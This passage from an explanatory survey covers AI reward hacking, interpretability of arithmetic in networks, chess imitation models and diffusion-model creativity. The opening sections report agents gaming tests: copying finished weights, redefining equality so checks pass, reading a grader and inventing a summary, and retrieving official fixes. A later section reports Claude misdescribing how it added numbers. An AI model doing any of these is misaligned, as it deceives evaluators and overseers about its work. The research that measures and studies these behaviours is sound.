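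Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, instead left an honest route open and planted a shortcut beside it. They gave seven agents data-analysis tasks, and language-model judges classified 57.1 per cent of 1,258 runs as reward hacking. In the task where this was most common, the agent had to predict a quantity

*y* = *β* · *x* + *b*ₑ + noise.

Here *x* is a list of 50 measurements and *e* identifies their source, such as a user or device. An honest agent can learn the weights *β*, but the measurements contain no information about *b*ₑ, the source's offset. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could recover the offset by averaging a source's known values. This raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources. The judges found reward hacking in 82.5 per cent of runs on this task.

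That figure probably overstates how often the agents did something plainly illegitimate. In half of the runs, the agents were told only to get a high public score. Averaging by source is also ordinary practice if the same sources will come up again, and the agents could not see the hidden test to check whether they would.

In the newest comparison between generations of models, Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 attempts that had passed one of five sets of tests. Language-model judges read the record of each attempt and counted a violation only if they found a concrete exploit, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. Violation rates were highest on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software and could sometimes find the official fix in the project's stored history.

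| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, and the task is then no longer counted. This explains little of the fall at Anthropic, because Fable 5 still had a violation on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not standardise the agents' access to the internet or to project histories, so they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. The judges' verdicts are also uncertain, since two of the researchers disagreed on five of the 39 attempts they independently labelled as earned or unearned.

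Reinforcement learning seems to make gaming more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before this training and one from after, across eight settings. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. In one setting, the agent had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a more general change in how the models reason.

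The relation between exploiting loopholes and capability is less clear. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists studies with opposing results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model examined tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability increased. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had acted on real systems during such tests.

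The rates differ so much from one test to another that an average would mean very little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them and recommends that anyone reporting a rate also state the number of independent runs, whether the agent could inspect the tests, how the evaluators identified an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

### Telling models not to cheat

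METR also tried adding instructions to its tasks, and Rogero reproduces the results. A participant in a short AI safety course repeated part of METR's work with o3. The task asks the agent to speed up a training program without much changing the weights it produces, and the agent can cheat by copying the finished weights and skipping the training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that adding a sentence forbidding this made no difference, but threatening disqualification did.

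| Experiment | Instruction | Gaming without it | Gaming with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in Rogero | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| METR, in Rogero | Use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 | Cheating will lead to disqualification | 10 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 on puzzles | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 92% | 1% |
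| Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | Avoid shortcuts that would not generalise | 60% | 54% |

METR's percentages are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 runs per instruction, so the apparent rise to 95 per cent could easily be chance. The seven agents also varied widely around their average. The warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by eight.

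Zhong's group got by far the largest effect, probably because their instruction gave the agent something else to do, though they compared it with an instruction to pass all the tests, which encouraged gaming. On the harder repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 still passed 54 per cent under similarly strict wording. When the researchers added a formal way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. At least for the OpenAI models, much of the gaming on impossible tasks seems to have occurred because they had no easy way to give up.

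Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They point out that developers could rarely write such specific instructions in real use, because they would not know all the possible exploits.

### Tricks that people already knew

Most of these rates measure how often models exploit a loophole, not how often they find one that nobody foresaw. In the impossible tasks and in BaitBench, the researchers created the loophole themselves. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro is closer to showing unanticipated solutions, since the benchmark's makers presumably did not want agents to find the official fixes, though looking up the answer is hardly an inventive solution.

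People have long used many of these tricks. Prasad and colleagues chose shortcuts already described in the research literature, and they cite a 2012 paper that documented one of them in winning entries to data-analysis competitions. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) identified 24 instances of reward hacking by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In 22 of them, the agent looked at which test questions a model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. In three of the four instances by GPT models, the agent reran the same procedure with different random starting numbers and kept the best result. Both practices are well known in statistics. Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that exploiting coding tests is a learned shortcut and not a sign of intelligence.

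A few cases look more inventive. The programming language Python lets people define when two objects count as equal. One of Zhong's impossible tests required a single value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counted as equal to any text. Another test required two objects to be unequal, then checked which came first in order, then required them to be equal. o3 rewrote the ordering check so that running it changed the result of later equality checks.

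Both tricks use familiar parts: Python programmers routinely define their own equality rules, and programs often store information about earlier steps. At most, the combinations are new, and someone may have published those before too. Zhong and colleagues sorted the exploits by method and did not try to establish whether any were new.

The CoastRunners agent is better evidence of independent discovery than a language model that finds a loophole. Circling for points is an old trick, but the agent had no descriptions of it to learn from. A language model's training data usually includes a great deal about how people cheat on tests. For recent models, it very probably also includes Krakovna's list, which has been on the web since 2018.

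## Algorithms found by taking networks apart

A trained system's moves and exploits show what it does but not how. A network that adds correctly could be using the column method taught in schools, a memorised table, or a method its designers never considered. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but even a tiny network may have more than 200,000, and reading them one by one does not reveal which method it uses.

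Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure a network's weights carry out. They run the network on many inputs and record its activations, the numbers its units produce along the way. They look for patterns, such as a unit whose output rises and falls at regular intervals as the input grows, and propose a procedure that would produce them. To test the proposal, they change some of the activations. They may set them to zero (ablation), replace them with the values the proposed procedure predicts, or paste in activations from a run on a different input (patching). A correct account should predict which changes make the network's answers worse and which have no effect.

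### Addition modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of this kind. The network it studies receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 becomes 37. Each number is represented by an arbitrary label, so the input doesn't indicate that 6 comes after 5. The network is a small transformer, the design behind most language models. An attention layer combines information about the two numbers, 512 units process it, and a final set of weights scores every possible answer.

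Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised them. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs showed no visible improvement for thousands more passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle. It represents *a* by the point at angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around. It stores the point as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and combines the points for *a* and *b* with two identities from school trigonometry:

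cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) · sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) · cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) · sin(*wb*)

Each possible answer *c* then gets the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) · cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) · sin(*wc*),

which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. The network needs no separate step for the division, because a full turn leads back to the start.

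Adding 8 and 6 on a clock face is a small example, with 12 in place of 113 and *k* = 1. The number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.866, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The identities give the sum a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866, which is the position of 2, at 60°. The answer 2 scores 0.5² + 0.866² = 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

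With 113 numbers on a single circle, neighbours can be only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network instead adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number after it about −2. A wrong answer may score close to 1 on some of the circles, but not on all five.

Nanda's group found the circles by splitting the network's activity into waves of different frequencies. They then altered the network and measured the average penalty, calculated as for predicting words but with natural logarithms. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives an average penalty of 4.73.

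| Change to the trained network | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the output of 433 units with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies' sines and cosines from the units' output | 5.27 |

The network does worse than random guessing without those sines and cosines. Removing the other frequencies slightly improves its performance, so they were apparently noise.

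The researchers also tracked the network's use of the five frequencies during training. The network did not use them for the first 1,400 passes, while it memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them increasingly, but its results on unseen pairs stayed flat. Those results jumped only when the memorised answers faded. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and the circles need smaller weights than a memorised table does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

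At pass 5,000, an investigator testing the network's answers would have found only memorisation, while one examining its weights would have found a partly built method for adding. Whether the ability was new at pass 10,000 therefore depends on whether the investigator checks the answers or the weights. Even with this explanation, Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when such a jump would occur.

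### The clock and the pizza

The same task seemed at first to have a second solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They named the method just described the Clock. In some of their networks the attention layer was fixed, so it could not multiply the two inputs together as the identities require. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points:

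midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)].

On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1, at 30°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and so does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name.

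The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Its score for an answer is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

and the first factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention and found that this formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, against 75 per cent for the Clock's. One circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of pairs. Three circles together reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

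*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that these are two methods, describing both as approximations of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 can only be 14. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split exactly in this way. Each frequency instead gives more weight to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus roughly doubles the number of frequencies.

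In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined the networks that Zhong's group had published. If a network used the Clock, the combined points should lie on the rim of a circle. The points filled a disc in both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, as they would if both networks simply added the two points. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They did find a differently shaped representation in networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together.

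This weakens the claim that small design changes lead training to entirely different procedures, though what counts as a different procedure is partly a matter of definition. It also casts some doubt on the original account of addition modulo 113. Most of the alterations in that study removed or kept whole frequencies, which the Clock and the Pizza share, so the results could not show how the network combined its two inputs. The findings about the circles and the five frequencies have held up better than the explanation of how the inputs are combined.

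### Unprogrammed methods, familiar mathematics

Nobody programmed trigonometry into these networks, and the training data consisted only of sums and their answers. Nanda and colleagues call the regular waves in the activations surprising, although they recorded no prediction beforehand. The procedure is plainly new relative to the training data, but people already knew the mathematics. Ptolemy used an equivalent of the two identities in the second century, and arithmetic on a circle is familiar to anyone who reads a clock. The Pizza algorithm has a better claim to be new, because Zhong and colleagues knew of no earlier description of it, but the formula for its midpoint is also standard trigonometry. Like the concepts extracted from AlphaZero, the algorithm has familiar parts that the network had to find without human examples.

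A network's method can also look stranger than it is if researchers examine it with the wrong tool. In networks that multiply modulo a prime, earlier studies had found all frequencies in use at once, which suggested a different and less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to an analysis suited to addition. An analysis suited to multiplication shows that the networks use logarithms, as slide rules do. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their places in this list, second and third, and reads off the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

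The circles recur in very different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. The method presumably keeps appearing for a reason that designers could learn, but the original studies worked backwards from finished networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that circles can represent modular addition but that this does not explain why training must find them, and it tries to derive them from statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished solution. If such theories succeed, future designers will be able to predict the solution, which the first designers could not do.

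### How language models add

A language model is trained on many explanations of how to add, so it could in principle have learned the schoolbook method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They substituted 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret, for the model's units, and traced which features influenced which. Each feature is active on few inputs and is often linked to a recognisable concept.

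To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. In one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do, but it does not carry a 1 from one column to the next.

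The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that looks nothing like a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if they had understood the feature correctly.

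When the model was asked how it had reached 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The same features were active as before, so it had not done the sum this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. Its explanation may therefore recombine human text even though its method does not. This makes asking a model how it found a solution a poor way to discover where the solution came from. Both parts of the model's method, estimating the sum and checking the last digit, are familiar to people too.

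Studies differ on how language models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds that they use "a bag of heuristics", many narrow rules each held by a single unit. One unit, for instance, favours results between 4 and 6. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use the Clock. The models represent each number on a helix, which winds around like a circle but also advances, so it records the number's size as well as its remainders.

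Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, also found circles in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To work out six months after August, the model unexpectedly converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February, rather than going halfway around the circle in which it represents the months. It adds on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the period of 12 that suits months. The same 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of those in their layer, do the adding for numbers, months and other repeating sequences.

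*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, the company that did this work, gives 6 + 8 as an example. The circle with period 2 shows that the sum is even, and the circle with period 10 shows that it ends in 4. A circle with period 100 gives its approximate value, which leaves only 14. The researchers say they were surprised that one mechanism served all these tasks. They confirmed it by changing the position on the circles, which changed the predicted month. But they had to amplify the activity to many times its natural strength, and they call their explanation incomplete.

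These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it also marks one position on a circle with period 10. Claude's two paths resemble Llama's precise small circles and imprecise large one. However, the studies used different models and methods, and none shows that language models in general add this way.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

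Chess programs usually look ahead using search algorithms that people designed. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, also has a policy network that proposes a move in a single pass, without trying out continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether that network had learned to look ahead on its own. They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find by rules of thumb, and altered the network's internal activity one square at a time. Changes at squares that pieces would move to later in the winning line had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move.

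This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues could not describe the algorithm. They also tested only one line of play at a time, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives, as search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

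Leela's network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. An investigator who judged Leela only by its moves would miss some of what it had learned. Looking ahead is one of the oldest ideas in computer chess. Leela's designers built it into the search, and training apparently produced some form of it in the network as well.

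### How much anyone has explained

Interpretability methods can find a procedure where none exists. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan that appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The account of addition modulo 113 is fairly safe from this objection, since the network did not use the five frequencies early in training and removing them later ruined its performance. Accounts of large models are rarely checked as thoroughly.

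These explanations are also partial. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A method that works on cases that are easier to understand will tend to find procedures people recognise, so the familiar arithmetic found so far does not show that the models' other procedures are familiar too.

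Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of its units have one main job, counting positive and negative outputs separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about what each unit responds to, researchers would still have to work out what millions of them compute together.

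Two of the leading teams have given up fully explaining networks as their main goal. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on addition modulo 113, and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now gave priority to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Their written reasoning therefore reveals less about how they reach a solution, and no one can fully explain what happens inside them.

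## Experiments in which the training data is fully known

Researchers can control what a network learns from even when they cannot explain what it does. If they choose the training data and keep a copy, they can check whether the network produces anything the data does not contain. They have done this with chess-playing networks, image generators, and language models trained only on old text.

### Chess networks that beat the players they imitate

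In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took their training data from about a billion chess games played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three networks, each only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. These networks only imitated people, unlike AlphaZero, which had improved by playing itself. Each learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without seeing a board, the rules or anyone's rating.

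The networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the network with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its players. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" for cases like the first two, where a model performs better than every source of its training data.

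The improvement came from how the networks picked their moves. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of the players find the one good move, and the other 60 per cent are split equally among six different mistakes. A network that imitates these players accurately gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. If it picks moves in those proportions, it plays the good move as often as the players do. But it can also favour more likely moves by raising every probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At *τ* = 0.5 the good move's probability becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73 per cent, and at *τ* = 0.25 it is 98 per cent. When *τ* is close to zero, the network nearly always plays the most likely move, which is the move that would win a vote among the players. Here that is the good move, even though most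 players missed it, because their votes are split among six different mistakes.

The two networks reached their ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, where the network imitates perfectly and every player contributes equally in every position, it cannot surpass its sources without a lower temperature. If the *k* players have average scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, the network's score at temperature 1 is

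(*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*,

and an average cannot exceed the highest of the numbers that go into it.

Most of the benefit came in a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to judge moves by the network limited to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and the vote removes the blunders.

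The effect disappears when players share their mistakes. If 55 per cent of them fall into the same trap, a network that always plays the likeliest move falls into it every time and does worse than they do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the network limited to 1500 gained nothing. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. The players' choices varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets. But the researchers could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. Three datasets are also too few to establish the cause.

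Under the voting explanation, the network is unlikely to play new moves, because the move with the most votes is by definition a popular one. The explanation is also incomplete, because most positions after about move 15 appear only once in the data, so the network must generalise from similar positions instead of counting votes. It could in principle find an original move in those positions, but Zhang and colleagues did not look for one. They state that their result is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

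### Sources that each know a part

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes other ways a model can surpass its sources. The team invented facts about fictional people and places, divided these facts among simulated experts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned them anywhere else.

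| Route | What the experts are like | What the model achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Each makes random errors of its own | Over 80% correct, from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts |
| Selection | Each knows one area and writes mostly about it | Nearly 100% correct, from experts who each knew 1% or 10% |
| Generalisation | None knows the answer, but between them they know its parts | 34% correct, against 20% for a simple guessing rule |

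Selection does not need a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 10 per cent of questions about codes, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. Each would score 50 per cent on an even mixture of the two kinds of question. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. The proof about chess players does not apply here, because it assumes that everyone contributes equally on every subject.

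Generalisation comes closest to producing something new. Suppose one expert writes that Mira Tolen works for the Ostrand Institute, and another writes that the Ostrand Institute is in Kelvo. The model has to combine these facts to answer where Mira Tolen's employer is. Abreu and colleagues trained the model on up to 80,000 such two-step facts, each with both steps known to the same expert, then tested it on pairs that no single expert knew. The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly but combined them correctly only a third of the time. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60 per cent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this is selection again rather than generalisation, because some expert knew each written step.

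All of these answers are recombinations, because each part has a source. Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme does not capture "skill discovery", which would presumably include invention. Control over the data was also incomplete, because the test of generalisation used a version of Meta's Llama that had already been trained on ordinary text and may have learned to chain facts together before the experiment began. Rewarding a model for correct answers is another way to teach it to combine skills.

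### Why an image generator's optimum is a copy

Diffusion models, which generate most kinds of synthetic image, learn to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to estimate the original with the smallest average squared error. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

With a finite training set, the estimate with the lowest penalty has an exact formula. For a noisy image *y* and noise of strength *σ*, it is a weighted average of the training images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

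estimate = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with each *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*σ*²).

Here ‖*y* − *x*ᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels, and *w*ᵢ is the probability that the noisy image began as *x*ᵢ. Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set contains one black pixel (0) and one white (1). If the noisy pixel is 0.6 and *σ* is 1, white gets a weight of 0.52 and black 0.48, so the estimate is grey. If *σ* is 0.1, white gets a weight of 0.99995. As the noise falls, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. This pulls the picture closer to that image, which increases that image's weight again, until the picture is a copy of it.

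A diffusion model that reached the exact optimum of its training objective could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from failing to reach that optimum. This counts as failure only under the objective as computed on the training set. The designers of a face generator want it to draw from the whole range of possible faces, so a model that only copied its training images would not meet their aim.

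### Pictures as mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli set out to explain why the networks fail in a useful way. They studied convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. As a result, the estimate for a pixel depends only on its neighbourhood, and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They worked out the best possible estimate under these two restrictions. The formula has the same form as before, but each pixel now has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches patches from anywhere in any training image. The result is a mosaic, in which one corner of the picture can converge on one training image and the opposite corner on another.

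Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image, with patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The only condition on a finished picture is that every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition because the patch around a white pixel contains six white pixels and three black, but stripes one pixel wide fail because the patch contains three white and six black. The number of pictures that qualify grows exponentially with the size of the image. Almost all of them contain edges between black and white, which neither training image has.

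To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They gave each network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The median *r*², which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from about 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the network and the dataset. The formula involves no training, but the researchers calibrated its one adjustable quantity, the patch size at each stage, to the trained networks. The patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels.

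These small patches explain a familiar fault in generated images, the wrong number of arms or legs. Each part of the picture forms without information about parts more than a few pixels away, so it can become a sleeve or a trouser leg regardless of how many there already are. The networks drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced them too when given the same noise.

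The theory is less accurate for networks that also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. For one such network, its median *r*² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. In many cases the network seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, and the theory does not explain how. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate sequences of symbols instead of pixel values, and finds that for masked models, which fill in hidden symbols, the two restrictions and the generation process do not fully determine the model's output.

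### What stops the networks from copying

Researchers disagree about what causes the restriction to small neighbourhoods. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, and even a simple linear method with no convolutions learns to rely on this similarity. A formula based on these correlations predicted a trained network's noise removal better than earlier formulas did. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) suggests that both causes probably contribute.

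In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither is enough. They trained variants of one standard network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started all of them from the same noise. The standard network shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again. Each extra shrinking step widens the area that can influence a pixel.

| Change to the network | Pictures it drew |
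|---|---|
| None | Fairly realistic faces, not in the training set |
| Four shrinking steps | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two shrinking steps | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer units in each layer | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges of the image joined | Faces with features out of place |

The data was the same in every row, so the data alone cannot explain the differences. The last two variants also had the same neighbourhood size as the standard network, so neighbourhood size cannot be the whole explanation either. One implication is that people helped produce the useful kind of failure. Designers presumably tried many networks over the years and kept the ones whose pictures looked good, without needing to know why the others copied or blurred.

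The length of training also matters. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The generated pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the set. Copying began only after about 300 steps for each photograph in the set, or 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000 and nearly ten million for the largest set. A designer who stopped at one million steps would get copies from the set of 1,000 and new faces from the largest set. Larger sets still delayed copying when every training step used all the photographs, so the delay was not due only to each photograph being used less often.

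### Different training images, nearly the same pictures

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on sets of faces with no image in common and had both generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced images from their own sets. With 1,000, the generated images resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either set. If generated faces were mosaics of training images, networks trained on different images might be expected to generate different faces.

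This happens with more than one network design. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compares seven diffusion models that use different networks and training methods but were trained on the same collection of everyday pictures. It finds that they turn the same noise into similar images.

Much of the agreement has a simple cause. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks of two designs on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. They then predicted the pictures from two statistics of the training images: the average image *μ*, and a table *Σ* that records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. When the starting noise *z* is strong, their prediction is roughly

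picture ≈ *μ* + *Σ*^½ · *z*.

Two large random samples of faces have almost the same *μ* and *Σ*, so the formula gives almost the same picture for both. The networks' pictures looked similar to the formula's, though they also depended on finer regularities that the formula leaves out. When the researchers divided the faces so that these statistics differed, the networks' pictures were much less alike.

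The agreement is compatible with the mosaic theory. Two sets of 100,000 faces contain many almost interchangeable patches of cheek and hair, so either set could supply nearly the same mosaic. But that overlap makes it harder to trace a part of the picture to a source, since the part would have looked much the same if any one photograph had been missing.

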